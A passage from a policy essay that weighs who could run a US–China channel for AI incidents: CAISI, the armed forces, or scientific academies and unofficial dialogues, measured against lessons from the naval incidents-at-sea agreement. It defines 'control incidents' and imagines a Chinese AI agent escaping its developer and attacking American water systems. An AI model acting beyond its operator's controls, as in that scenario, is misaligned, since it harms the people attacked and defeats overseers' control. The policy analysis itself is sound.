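CAISI cannot compel AI companies to act, but export control officials, who also belong to the Commerce Department, can. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a version of Mythos with added safeguards. Three days later the Trump administration restricted foreign access to both models under export control law, and the company withdrew Fable 5 from public use, as MacCarthy and Schonander recount. The government had lifted the controls on Fable 5 by mid-July.

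An executive order of 2 June set up a classified system for testing models before release. National security agencies lead it, in coordination with CAISI, and are to devise a secret benchmark for advanced cyber abilities. A model that passes the threshold becomes a "covered frontier model", and the order encourages its developer to give the government up to 30 days' access before release. CAISI therefore has a part in the most consequential American testing, but its staff could not tell a Chinese colleague what score Washington considers dangerous. CAISI's own mandate is to lead unclassified evaluations, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. Other agencies also handle most of the work on nuclear risks. The Energy Department's nuclear security agency has tested Anthropic's models in a Top Secret setting since April 2024.

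CAISI has also had trouble keeping a director. In April 2026 the White House pushed out Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days into the job. Asia Society attributes this to his time at Anthropic, which was in dispute with the administration. Many people who can test frontier models learned how at the companies that build them, so ruling out candidates because of a former employer leaves few to choose from. The Commerce Department then chose Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science. He resigned in July, three months after his selection, according to PYMNTS's *US AI Safety Chief Chris Fall Resigns After 3 Months* (2026). By early November CAISI still had only an acting director, who also ran its parent institute, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). CAISI's budget was $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British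 counterpart's.

In June officials also reportedly told CAISI to pause publication of its model evaluations while the executive order took effect. ABC News reported in November that CAISI had stopped publishing its research, and that in August Congress had begun asking why. But CAISI still released the GLM-5.2 assessment on 17 July, according to NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), and later published results for Kimi K3. NIST's list of CAISI's work also includes an item on GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released in August. All three models are Chinese, so officials may have held back reports on American models and allowed the others, although a short list of publications is weak evidence for that.

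In October the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would report to the science adviser, Michael Kratsios, and the cyber director, Sean Cairncross. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) attributes this to the news site The Information, which quoted a White House official's complaint about poor coordination with the Commerce Department. That month Trump also gave the job of coordinating federal AI policy to Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. ABC News reported that some critics feared the White House would alter or mute the centre's findings, while others hoped the centre would gain prominence and money. Congress could make CAISI more secure by writing it into law, and a House committee advanced a bill to do so in June, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced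 by House Science* (2026).

Despite all this, CAISI worked with the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's civilian cybersecurity agency (CISA) to define a "control incident", a definition the September agreement lacks. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026) defines it as an incident in which an AI agent, a system that acts by itself in pursuit of a goal, takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take and that breach its operator's controls. A near-miss is an event that could easily have become a control incident.

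The definition is useful but narrow. If criminals used a Chinese model to break into American power companies, this would not be a control incident, because the model would be following instructions. Evaluators from the two countries could sensibly spend a first meeting deciding whether their channel should cover such misuse as well as control incidents.

### Who does this work in China

The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), the body that sounds most like CAISI's counterpart, is a network of existing institutions, not a government agency. It appeared in February 2025, around the time of the Paris AI summit, with support from senior figures such as the computer scientist Andrew Yao and Xue Lan of Tsinghua University. CnAISDA does not test models itself, though several of its members do.

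Shanghai AI Laboratory has the strongest public record of the members. Besides the tests that Clark compared with Anthropic's, it published a framework for managing frontier AI risks in July 2025 with Concordia AI, which connects Chinese and Western safety researchers. Another member, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, has been on an American trade blacklist since 2025, which would make it an awkward partner.

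The Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance was founded in February 2025. Its head, Zeng Yi, is a scientist at the Chinese Academy of Sciences and has served on a United Nations advisory body on AI. Asia Society suggests watching whether he joins the Chinese delegation, as a sign of how seriously Beijing takes the technical side of the dialogue.

Chinese and US lists of AI dangers already overlap, so evaluators would not have to invent a common one. In September 2025, China's cybersecurity standards committee and its national computer emergency team issued a second version of their AI Safety Governance Framework, under the guidance of the cyberspace regulator. It covers loss of control and misuse in cyberattacks and in nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and it grades risks by severity. CAISI's mandate also includes cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons.

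Chinese testers probably have less access to their country's companies and secrets than American testers have to theirs. Asia Society finds that CnAISDA has good relations with leading developers, but sees no sign that Chinese evaluators are as embedded in the laboratories as CAISI's are. They also don't seem to have comparable ties to cyber and biosecurity bodies, or a way to test models under classified conditions.

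### Expertise in one office, authority in another

Asia Society calls these arrangements the expertise-authority gap. In both countries, the people who know most about testing frontier models have little power to act on their findings, and the people with power mostly cannot do the testing. Asia Society argues that when leaders endorse talks under these conditions, they create a channel but not a lasting process.

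The events of 2026 mostly support this. The evaluators at CAISI did not decide whether Fable 5 stayed on sale, who led them or, it seems, which of their reports came out. Government decisions created the gap, however, and governments can close it. Moving CAISI's senior staff to the White House closes it crudely. The move gives them better access to people who can act on a warning, but it also exposes them to White House anger over other issues. Weinberger disrupted the naval review of 1985 from one level above the navy, and the evaluators would work even closer to the politicians.

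A Chinese institute with a stronger mandate would face a similar trade-off. If Beijing gave Shanghai AI Laboratory the right to demand information from companies and speak for the state, the laboratory would also have to clear its statements with the security ministries. Its researchers might then talk to the Americans less freely than they can now.

### Little contact so far

Government AI testers from allied countries already work together. The US Commerce and State Departments launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco in November 2024, with members from a broad range of countries but not China. The network, since renamed the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science, has published a list of key practices and open questions. The American and British institutes have also tested a model together before its release, when both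 still had "Safety" in their names, and they worked jointly again in the summer of 2026, according to NIST's list.

When two teams test the same model in such an exercise and get different scores, they have to explain their work to each other to find out why. These exercises also depend on trust between the governments and on a company willing to give both of them access to an unreleased model. China and the United States have neither, but they could use open-weight models instead. CAISI and a Chinese institute could each download the same model, run the same public benchmark and compare results. They would already have ExploitBench in common. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai published GLM-5.3's score on that benchmark when it released the model.

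Nothing like this seems to have happened. Asia Society finds that American officials, including CAISI's, have not engaged seriously with China's safety researchers, even at international meetings both attended. The Geneva talks did not bring evaluators together either, because Beijing sent foreign policy experts. Evaluators may have advised the trade negotiators in 2026, but the two countries' evaluators have no working relationship like the one Weinel and Alekseyev built in a year.

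### Rivals who might still talk

CAISI's mandate gives Beijing reason for caution because it requires the centre to assess "adversary" AI systems, look for hidden malicious behaviour in them and help ensure American dominance of international standards. CAISI has published assessments of various models, including several from DeepSeek. Its main finding on DeepSeek V4 Pro was that the model trailed the American frontier by about eight months, Digital Watch reported in *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. Measuring the lag can help predict when Chinese models will acquire a dangerous skill that American ones already have, but it mainly shows who is ahead.

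The GLM-5.2 report is fairer than this mandate might suggest. CAISI said the model was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release and found it harder to hijack than other Chinese open-weight models. It also listed Z.ai's claims beside its own results and disclosed its test settings, so a Chinese engineer could learn from the report and dispute its findings.

The navies were rivals too, and much of INCSEA concerned ships that were spying on each other, so rivalry alone does not disqualify CAISI. But CAISI, unlike the navies, publishes assessments of its rival's products that prospective buyers can use. Its mandate includes tracking the adoption of foreign models, and Z.ai, which makes such models, is a listed company. A Chinese evaluator who admitted a weakness in private might reasonably expect CAISI to include it in its next public assessment. CAISI would need a firm rule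 against using anything it learned through the channel in those assessments, and probably separate staff for the two jobs.

### The institutes against the six conditions

1. A true counterpart: partly. The testers match in trade but not in standing, because CAISI is a government office and Shanghai AI Laboratory needs a designation from Beijing before it can speak for China. Beijing could supply one quickly. Asia Society thinks the dialogue itself may push China to concentrate its testing in a few empowered institutions.

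2. A shared danger: weakly. No evaluator drowns when a model misbehaves. The institutes share a professional fear of clearing a model that later does serious harm, which is real but much less pressing than a collision. They might also value the standing that a channel would give them, as the Soviet Navy may have done, and an office with $10 million a year has plenty of standing to gain.

3. Command over the conduct complained of: no. This is their worst score. Z.ai delayed the public release of GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while security partners tested it, but the company made that decision. If Washington complained about a Chinese model, Shanghai AI Laboratory could confirm the problem and then write to somebody. CAISI could do no more about an American one.

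4. First-hand knowledge of incidents: partly, and unequally. CAISI can download most leading Chinese models and examine them, whereas Chinese evaluators cannot do the same with closed American ones. Anthropic refused a Chinese think tank's request for access to Mythos. Knowing a model is also different from knowing what happened in an incident, and for that both sides depend on companies to report. The October guidance asks American developers to notify the government, but it is voluntary, and NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) still lists the sharing of incident information as future work. Speed is a further problem. CAISI finished its assessment of GLM-5.2 22 days after the model's release, and a warning may need an answer the same night.

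5. Regular private contact: not yet. The subject would suit it, since new models appear every few weeks and give evaluators something to discuss when nothing has gone wrong. It is also dull enough to attract few cameras.

6. A mandate from national leaders: only indirectly. Bessent has said that the two sides will compare testing methods, so the evaluators' subject is on the agenda that Trump and Xi approved. Neither government has publicly given the work to an institute. An American evaluator who took it on would also want to know who would be running CAISI by the second meeting.

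## The case for the armed forces

Military commanders can order a halt to an AI incident, at least where their own units are involved, whereas evaluators can only explain it. If an American drone flies too close to a Chinese destroyer, someone in the US chain of command can recall it or change the orders for the next one. Armed forces also staff their command posts day and night, as Washington and Moscow did with their nuclear risk reduction centres, so a warning at any hour would reach people whose job is to deal with it.

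The two militaries also deal with each other regularly. Winkler lists more than 300 reportable incidents since 1972 between American forces and the Soviet, Russian and Chinese navies, according to Bogart's review of *Incidents at Sea*. The United States and China are now developing uncrewed ships and aircraft for the same waters, and software will steer more and more of them. If an American craft steered by AI ever collides with a Chinese one, it will probably be in those waters.

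### An incidents agreement for machines

In *AI and International Stability* (2021), Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, proposed a version of INCSEA for autonomous systems, which they called an international autonomous incidents agreement.

INCSEA relied on the judgment of captains. A captain with orders to defend a territorial claim without starting a war can work out what those orders require in a difficult situation. Horowitz and Scharre wrote that no machine could do this, and that an autonomous system would follow its program even when its commander would want it to stop. AI models have since become much better at following loose instructions, but other problems remain however capable the machine is. Nobody can recall a drone that has lost its radio link, even if the leaders on both sides have agreed to a ceasefire.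 And when a drone opens fire, the other side cannot tell whether someone ordered it to or something went wrong.

Governments once had a similar problem with warships and privateers (private vessels licensed to attack enemy trade), which they could not supervise at sea. Maritime prize law set out which ships these vessels could attack, how ships had to identify themselves, and how to treat captured cargo and crews. Horowitz and Scharre wanted comparable rules for autonomous craft, mainly at sea and in the air. The two militaries would share information about deployments in disputed areas and consult when questions arose, possibly with a hotline for incidents in progress.

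The rules would govern how a craft behaves, such as whether it keeps a safe distance, because the other side can observe that. The other side cannot inspect the craft's software, which makes autonomy a poor subject for arms control. Ideally, breaking a rule would hurt the side that broke it. For example, a country could declare that its autonomous ships never fire first but always fire back, so that an opponent would have little to gain by shooting at one.

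Horowitz and Scharre also suggested that craft signal how autonomous they are, through paint, lights, flags or radio broadcasts. This part of the proposal is weaker. A fighter pilot can tip a wing to show real missiles, but a light that means "this boat is steering itself" doesn't prove that it is, and many craft can switch between modes. Horowitz and Scharre accept that a signal the other side trusted but misunderstood could be at least as dangerous as no signal. They see a similar difficulty with their idea of closing some areas to autonomous systems. Governments most need such areas where they dispute a border or a stretch of sea, but a country that kept its drones out of a disputed area might seem to be giving up its claim.

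They offered all this as material for further study. Founders Pledge later gave CNAS $100,000 to study whether such an agreement was feasible, according to its *Developing Guardrails for Military AI Risks*. The grant paid for work on confidence-building measures, the steps rivals take to avoid an accidental war. One participant in a project workshop thought that people had spent more hours on such measures for uncrewed systems that day than in all the time before.

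The most detailed follow-up is Thomas Shugart's *Autonomy and International Stability* (CNAS, 2024), which proposes building on existing agreements. The United States and its allies would first declare their own rules for uncrewed craft. The United States would then use its maritime talks with China to agree on a few minimal measures. Fuller measures could come later, such as radio frequencies on which crewed ships could reach uncrewed ones, a promise not to blind their navigation sensors, and a ban on putting nuclear weapons aboard. Shugart also recommends a way for a side to signal that it has lost control of a craft, which would amount to a small incident channel for uncrewed craft rather than AI models.

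Shugart's work also casts doubt on the autonomy signals. He lists what each side could check for itself, including a craft's position, movements, lights and, in some cases, weapons. But he says outsiders can't readily verify whether software or a remote operator is steering. The sensible conclusion is to write rules that apply in either case. That would make an agreement easier to reach but leave little in it about AI, since a rule about safe distances, for example, would be the same for a drone steered by a person.

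Such rules would fill a real gap. In March 2023 a Russian fighter dumped fuel in the path of an American drone over the Black Sea, then struck it, and the drone was lost. Shugart's CNAS study, *Uncrewed but Confident* (2024), notes that the pilot would have violated INCSEA if the drone had carried a crew. But Shugart doubts that any agreement would have prevented the collision, because these measures help only governments that want to avoid trouble. He would also let either side suspend the new rules at any time, and he expects that one or both might set them aside in a serious crisis. Horowitz returns to the idea in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* and also thinks it would work best in peacetime. These are large concessions if the aim is a channel that survives crises.

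### The American and Chinese version of INCSEA

The United States and China have had their own maritime safety agreement since 19 January 1998, when their defence ministries signed the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement (MMCA). The Americans left the words "incidents at sea" out of the title to avoid suggesting a new Cold War, but they kept much of INCSEA's content, as Winkler explains in his 2023 article for the U.S. Naval Institute. The two sides agreed to consult every year, take turns as host and keep the details private.

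The MMCA lacked the signals that American and Soviet captains had used to announce their next move. The navies of the western Pacific filled this gap with a shared code, which a working group introduced in 2000 and 21 navies reaffirmed at Qingdao in April 2014. That November, Defense Secretary Chuck Hagel and his Chinese counterpart, Chang Wanquan, signed a memorandum on rules of behaviour for encounters at sea and in the air. It borrowed INCSEA's rule against simulating attacks by aiming guns, fire-control radars or torpedo tubes. Ten months later the two countries added rules for encounters between aircraft. Their written agreements then covered most of what the American and Soviet navies had, but dangerous encounters continued.

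Winkler, a consultant to the American delegation, gives several reasons. One is that the two countries disagree about the law of the sea. A coastal state has rights over the resources within 200 miles of its shore. China and several other states argue that these rights go beyond economics, and China wants to keep foreign forces out of what it considers its home waters. The United States regards these as international waters, where its ships may operate freely. So when an American officer complains that a Chinese ship came too close, his Chinese counterpart can answer that the Americans should not have been there. The Soviet Union, by contrast, had a global fleet and shared the American interest in free navigation, according to *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement*, an article that argues against such an agreement.

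Another reason is that Chinese crews may be doing what their leaders want. Winkler quotes Admiral Samuel Paparo, then the nominee to lead American forces in the Indo-Pacific, who believed the crews had "been directed to be more aggressive". Soviet admirals could punish a pilot who broke the rules. If Paparo was right, a complaint to China can do little, because its admirals can hardly punish pilots for obeying orders. Winkler also blames publicity, which makes it harder still to admit fault.

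Winkler's remaining reason is that the MMCA and the 2014 rules, unlike INCSEA, are only agreements between ministries. A promise by one Chinese ministry does not seem to bind the rest of the government, and over two decades Beijing has repeatedly told the defence ministry to break off contacts, usually over US actions on Taiwan. In August 2022, after House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan, Beijing cancelled the MMCA meetings and other defence talks, and Xi did not agree to reopen the military lines until November 2023.

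This is probably the weakest of Winkler's explanations. In China the order to break off contact comes from the top, so a leader's signature would help only if Xi felt more bound by his own promise than by his minister's. Such orders and the dispute over the law of the sea would have caused trouble whoever had signed. The explanation is still the most hopeful one, because the two leaders could fix the problem by signing an agreement themselves. It would also favour the AI incident channel, which Trump and Xi personally approved.

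Shugart writes that Beijing seems to regard military contact as a reward for what it sees as less hostile American behaviour, whereas Washington regards it as a tool that is most useful when relations are worst. If Beijing grants a channel as a reward, it will close that channel during political crises, just when somebody needs it.

### The military lines in November 2026

These lines are open for now. Officials from the two militaries met in Washington on 2 and 3 November for the fourth session of their Crisis Communication and Prevention Working Group, according to China's defence ministry in Global Times' *Chinese and US defense establishments maintain coordination on dialogues at different levels* (2026). The two sides then held the annual MMCA session in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November and reviewed how they had applied the 2014 rules, according to China Military Online's *China, US hold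 annual session of 2026 Military Maritime Consultative Agreement* (2026). The Shanghai session began two days after Washington tightened its chip restrictions. Both it and the Shenzhen summit that week went ahead, which is mildly encouraging.

The officials at these meetings do not always command ships and aircraft. Newsroom America's *U.S., China Hold Annual Crisis Communications Talks in Washington* (2026) names the two who met in Washington. Cynthia Carras is the principal director for China, Taiwan and Mongolia in the policy office of the Department of War, as the Defense Department now calls itself. Senior Colonel Wang Wei is deputy director of the Americas and Oceania bureau in the People's Liberation Army (PLA) office that handles foreign militaries. They are well matched, but their work is closer to diplomacy than to Weinel's or Alekseyev's. The Shanghai talks may be closer to the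 naval model, since Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026) reports that the PLA Navy announced them.

The Chinese side publicly described both meetings as a way of carrying out what the two presidents had agreed. That is useful while the presidents get on, but if they fall out, Chinese officers will have no obvious reason of their own to offer for another meeting. In 1980, Soviet delegates could justify meeting on the grounds that their navy had not invaded Afghanistan.

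In September the two militaries also agreed to sign a new memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible, according to Xinhua's *Chinese, U.S. militaries agree to strengthen crisis communication, prevention* (2026). On 15 November the Russian magazine *Profile*, citing the South China Morning Post, reported that the two sides were trying to reach agreement before the Shenzhen summit but that divisions within the US administration were slowing the talks. If the report is right, Beijing is not always the side that delays agreements. The militaries do not seem to have signed anything in Shenzhen.

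### What the leaders have said about AI weapons

If the armed forces ran the channel, they would have at least one existing agreement to build on. In Lima in November 2024, President Joe Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) adds that they agreed to avoid integrating AI into nuclear command and control, but Horowitz mentions only human control. The difference matters because a human who makes the decision can still rely on a machine for the facts. In 1983 a Soviet warning system, which did not use AI, reported an American nuclear attack. The watch officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged that the system was malfunctioning and reported a malfunction instead of an attack. Horowitz worries that an officer who trusted an AI system too much would be less likely to question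 such a warning.

Within days of the Lima agreement, the Chinese defence minister refused to meet his American counterpart, the first such breakdown in a year (Robertson, 2024, *China defense minister declines US meeting, breaking military talks*).

Trump and Xi went further in Shenzhen, according to Bessent. He said in a television interview, reported by AsiaOne, that they had agreed humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions". These are very different standards. A drone might need a person's approval to fire at an incoming missile under the first, while under the second it could do a great deal by itself if the action wasn't considered major.

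Bessent did not say which standard applies or who decides what counts as major. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported on 28 November that neither government had explained how the understanding would work. It is also unclear whether Beijing has confirmed Bessent's wording. INCSEA's rules were general too, but a captain could see a mock attack from the bridge, whereas the target of a strike cannot see whether a person approved it.

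### When the incident is not military

The main objection to making the armed forces the owner of the incident channel is that they do not build frontier models. If a Chinese developer lost control of a model, the PLA would have no units of its own to recall or question, and its officers would hear about it second-hand, as He Lifeng would. Agreements modeled on INCSEA already face a similar problem at sea. *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement* points out that Chinese law enforcement vessels, fishing trawlers and small cargo ships do most of the harassing of American ships, and that an agreement between navies would not apply to them. An AI agreement between armed forces would likewise leave out the companies and their customers.

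Xi chairs the party commission that commands the PLA, so a warning that reaches senior PLA officers is only a few steps from him. But PLA officers have no authority over the cyberspace regulator or a company's engineers, and the party can close the channel with one instruction.

Having the armed forces run the channel could also make an accident look like an attack. Suppose an AI agent escapes its developer's control in China and breaks into the computers of American water companies, and a PLA colonel telephones the Pentagon to explain. Because the PLA would carry out such an attack in wartime, the officer who takes the call has to wonder whether it is a warning or a cover story, and works alongside people whose job is to assume the worst. Tsinghua CISS, a security studies centre in Beijing, warns that even without this complication, governments could easily mistake AI-enabled cyber incidents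 for deliberate escalation.

Horowitz notes that it is difficult to show that a software failure was an accident. A commander can at least say that his own forces were not responsible, which no evaluator can know. A guilty commander would say the same, so the statement's credibility depends on the relationship between the two militaries.

Supporters of military ownership could reply that the line should cover only weapons. This answers most of the objections, because the militaries would then be discussing their own equipment and orders. Some cases would remain unsettled, since the same model might find software flaws for both a bank and a cyber command. But the September agreement dealt with military crisis communication separately from the AI channel, and the Chinese account of the unfinished details concerned loss of control and major risks from models, not drones. A weapons line would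 therefore usefully complement the incident channel, but somebody else would still have to run that channel.

The armed forces therefore need two sets of scores on the six conditions.

| Condition | Uncrewed weapons at sea or in the air | Incidents with frontier models |
|---|---|---|
| A true counterpart | Yes, if the navies run the line; less so if policy officials do | No command on either side is responsible for AI developers |
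| A shared danger | Yes, but weaker when nobody is aboard | Only indirectly, if an accident is mistaken for an attack |
| Command over the conduct complained of | Yes, unless national leaders ordered it | No |
| First-hand knowledge of incidents | Good on what the craft did, poor on why | Poor |
| Regular private contact | Regular for now; privacy is doubtful | None known |
| A mandate from national leaders | Partial: the agreements are between ministries, and Shenzhen is still unexplained | The leaders approved a channel but did not publicly give it to the military |

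The first column shows the best record of any candidate so far, though the score for shared danger may get worse. A Cold War collision could drown sailors on both sides, and their admirals knew it, but nobody died when the Russian fighter hit the American drone. Shugart thinks uncrewed craft could even help stabilize a crisis, because a government can sacrifice one to make a point without killing anybody. He may be right, but admirals have less reason to talk to the other side when they have lost only a machine.

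## The case for scientific academies and unofficial expert dialogues

Scientists can often keep talking after governments have told their military officers and officials to stop. Diplomats use "Track II" for talks between experts who do not represent their governments, though the experts may report to them. Official US–China talks on AI were stalled from early 2025 until the Beijing summit of May 2026, according to Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026). During that time, unofficial groups from both countries discussed AI in Shanghai and Beijing.

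Scientists from rival countries also read the same papers and can check each other's reasoning. They tend to keep their jobs when a president or a Treasury secretary leaves. The best test of these advantages is the Committee on International Security and Arms Control, which the US National Academy of Sciences set up in 1980. It has discussed nuclear weapons with Soviet, Russian and Chinese scientists ever since. The committee had three chairs in the first thirty years of its talks with Chinese scientists, a period in which the United States had six presidents.

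### Soviet scientists with instructions

The American and Soviet academies had exchanged scientists since 1959, according to the National Research Council's *Scientists, Engineers, and Track-Two Diplomacy* (2004), the American academy's own history of the relationship. In February 1980 the American academy suspended joint seminars to protest the Soviet government's exile of the physicist Andrei Sakharov. The suspension lasted until 1985, but the academy considered arms control important enough to exempt.

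The Soviet scientists needed permission from the Communist Party. The Bukovsky Archive's *US and Soviet Academies of Science* (2016) reproduces the decision of 16 December 1980 that allowed preliminary talks. The decision required the Soviet academy to clear its delegation and its instructions with the party's science department and the foreign ministry, then submit both to the Central Committee for confirmation. The two sides held an exploratory meeting in June 1981 and their first full one in January 1982. By 2004 they had met 30 times.

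The American committee was freer, though it also worked closely with its government. It issued no communiqués or public reports, but it told US officials what it planned to discuss and what the other side had said. The two delegations also merged their proposals into one agenda for a meeting in Washington in April 1986, according to a National Academy of Sciences summary (1986).

Even in private, the Soviet scientists followed a tight script from the Kremlin for years, recalled William Perry, a committee member who later became defense secretary. *Science Diplomacy for Nuclear Security* (Lowenthal 2011) reports that he first heard them disagree with each other in about 1987. By then, a Soviet admiral had already admitted a pilot's violation at a naval review, so permission to speak evidently helped more than a shared discipline.

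Wolfgang Panofsky, the physicist who chaired the committee in the late 1980s, had learned this in 1959, when he led the American side in technical talks on detecting nuclear tests in space. Whenever the scientists disagreed, the Soviets argued that a ban would be easier to verify than the Americans thought, which was also their government's position. *Controlled Exchanges* (Wang, 2019) quotes Panofsky's conclusion that the attempt to separate science from politics was "essentially a failure".

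The years of scripted meetings were still useful, because some of the Soviet participants became influential. In early 1983 the physicist Evgeny Velikhov discussed a possible ban on antisatellite weapons with the American committee, according to Physics Today. He later advised Mikhail Gorbachev, under whom Soviet academics joined official delegations to disarmament talks. The National Research Council says the committee's meetings complemented official negotiations, but does not name any agreement that resulted from them.

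The most striking technical success of those years came from a different American group, the Natural Resources Defense Council, working with the Soviet academy. In July 1989 the two used a Soviet warship carrying a nuclear-armed missile to test whether inspectors could verify a limit on such missiles without learning how the warheads were built. Radiation detectors on the ship and in a helicopter found the warhead, and the Soviet Union's chief weapons designer confirmed that the readings did not reveal its design. Lowenthal, who directed the Academy's committee, notes that the two governments had agreed to do experiments like this but had not done them. The scientists could do theirs only because Gorbachev lent them a warship.

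### Thirty years of talks with Chinese scientists

Panofsky, who was already advising China on a particle accelerator, opened the Chinese talks in Beijing in May 1988. About thirty people came to hear him, including the chief designer of China's hydrogen bomb. They asked who paid for his committee, and he said private foundations did. One attendee pointed out that if the Chinese side took government money, its members would not be speaking as independent scientists.

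They did take it, and they were not independent. Zhu Guangya, a leader of the nuclear weapons programme, had to get clearance from the Central Military Commission before his scientists could hold a formal meeting that October. Wang cites a participant, Hu Side, who later recalled that they reported to Zhu every night and that he suggested what to ask and which opinions to express. The American delegation had prepared with a day of meetings in Washington that included State Department officials.

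This supervision had an advantage, because the Americans were in effect talking through Zhu's scientists to Zhu himself, who could advise China's leaders. China joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1992 and signed the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty in 1996. Panofsky believed that the talks had helped persuade Beijing to give up its claim to a right to peaceful nuclear explosions, and his colleague Richard Garwin counted China's signature of the test ban among their achievements. Both men had an interest in crediting their own work. A Chinese physicist who had argued with Panofsky about such explosions did change his mind, but said it was because of the pollution they would cause. Wang considers the influence plausible but cannot confirm it while the Chinese archives are closed.

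Some smaller results are easier to document. The two groups published an English–Chinese glossary of nuclear security terms in 2008. They also arranged the first meeting between American and Chinese nuclear laboratory and forensic experts, which helped lead to joint work on protecting nuclear material.

Some crises disrupted the talks. After the Chinese government crushed the Tiananmen protests in June 1989, the American academy halted its exchanges with China, and the arms control groups did not meet again until October 1991. The joint laboratory work ended in 1999 amid accusations that China had stolen American nuclear secrets. The committee's own dialogue survived both crises. The National Academies' *CISAC Security Dialogues* describes two sets of talks with China, one with the nuclear weapons establishment and another with military cyber institutes. The cyber talks cover crisis management,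 so they are the Academy's closest existing forum to an AI incident channel.

However, these conversations did not lead to a lasting official one. As late as 2022, the two governments had never held a dedicated dialogue on strategic nuclear issues, according to *US China Strategic Nuclear Dialogues* (Santoro, 2022). A Pentagon agency had spent about $5 million over 15 years on a separate series of unofficial nuclear talks. It stopped funding them in 2019, partly because Beijing would not agree to official talks, according to CGSR, a research centre at the Lawrence Livermore nuclear weapons laboratory. Experts can evidently discuss a subject for decades without getting their governments to hold lasting official talks on it.

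### The AI dialogues

The nearest equivalent for AI is the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings that began in Britain in October 2023. Signatories to its statements include three winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour: Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao. In Beijing in March 2024, the signatories proposed red lines for AI, such as a ban on systems that copy or improve themselves without human approval. In Venice that September, they asked governments to prepare jointly for AI emergencies, including through incident reporting. In Shanghai in July 2025, they called on developers to show that systems were safe before deploying them, and on governments to agree on red lines that each could verify.

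The Venice statement comes closest to the channel that Trump and Xi approved two years later. But its signatories recommended a system for governments to run and did not offer to staff it themselves.

Concordia AI, based in Beijing, does much of the work of connecting Chinese and foreign experts between such meetings. It explains Chinese safety research and policy to foreigners, partly through its newsletter, AI Safety in China. Panofsky relied on a friend, the Chinese American physicist T. D. Lee, to get him a lunch with Zhu. An organization that knows both communities can make such introductions routinely, though it has no power over AI developers.

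Other dialogues rely more on former officials. The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and Tsinghua University's security centre have held talks on AI and national security since 2019. Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, led the Tsinghua side. The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *Consensus Agreement* (2025) describes an October 2025 meeting in Beijing where former officials, academics and people from industry discussed AI and proposals for more contact between the governments. Another group met in Beijing that December to discuss AI's effect on nuclear security and how to prevent crises, according to CUSEF (2025), a Hong Kong foundation that supported the event. AI was also on the agenda when nuclear security experts met in Beijing in July 2026. Thorpe, writing for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, says official channels were down at the time.

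### Did any of this change policy?

The sequence of events in 2026 looks promising for the experts. At Davos in January, a scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences called for the official dialogue to resume. In February, Fu Ying urged cooperation on catastrophic AI risks at the Munich Security Conference, as AI Safety in China reported. In May, the two governments agreed to talk.

A new model is a more likely cause. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Anthropic announced Mythos in April and that the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks raised concern in Washington and Beijing. Before the summit, Bessent spoke of a "step change" in the power of one language model over the previous month. He wanted to keep such models away from criminals and terrorists, and he negotiated through the trade teams rather than a Track II dialogue.

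The experts may still have made the idea familiar, particularly in Beijing. China's official risk framework of September 2025 covered loss of control, a danger the scientists in Shanghai had stressed two months earlier. But its drafters had probably started work before that meeting, and Chinese researchers were studying the problem anyway. There is no good public evidence that any of these dialogues changed either government's policy in 2025 or 2026.

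### What a scientist could do with a warning

Suppose a professor at Tsinghua hears that a Chinese developer has lost control of a model, and calls a colleague at Stanford. The professor has probably heard this second-hand, because developers keep the records of what their models did. Neither scientist can order the developer to shut anything down. The colleague may be asleep, and has no duty to answer or to tell the US government. If the Chinese government has not approved the call, the professor may also be revealing a state secret.

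An expert's reassurance could be worse than none if the expert doesn't know about secret work. In the late 1980s, American virologists attended a workshop with Soviet colleagues and visited several institutes, where the quality of the science disappointed them. Years later they learned that the Soviet side had excluded Biopreparat, a huge complex that did biological research for the military, according to the National Research Council. A Chinese or American academic with no access to classified AI work could be just as wrong about it, even when speaking in good faith.

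Security rules also make these exchanges harder. In the 1980s the US government refused some Soviet scientists visas and restricted which laboratories others could visit. This was partly justified, because Moscow had given exchange visitors information to collect. But in 1982 a panel convened by the Academy found that universities and open science accounted for an insignificant part of the technology the Soviets had obtained. Wagner and Simon (2026), in *Community Guidelines for Smart Openness in US Research Collaboration*, blame a steep decline in US–China research cooperation on focusing exclusively on security. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, which helped host the scientists' 2024 meeting, is blacklisted, so an American invited back would be wise to get legal advice.

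Some American supporters of dialogue make it sound risky for the Chinese. Jeannette Chu, a former export control attaché at the US embassy in Beijing, argued in July that talks let Washington see where China is succeeding and failing with AI. Without them, she said, it would be unable to understand China's vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit it". A Chinese researcher who read that in Chow's report would be reluctant to describe an accident.

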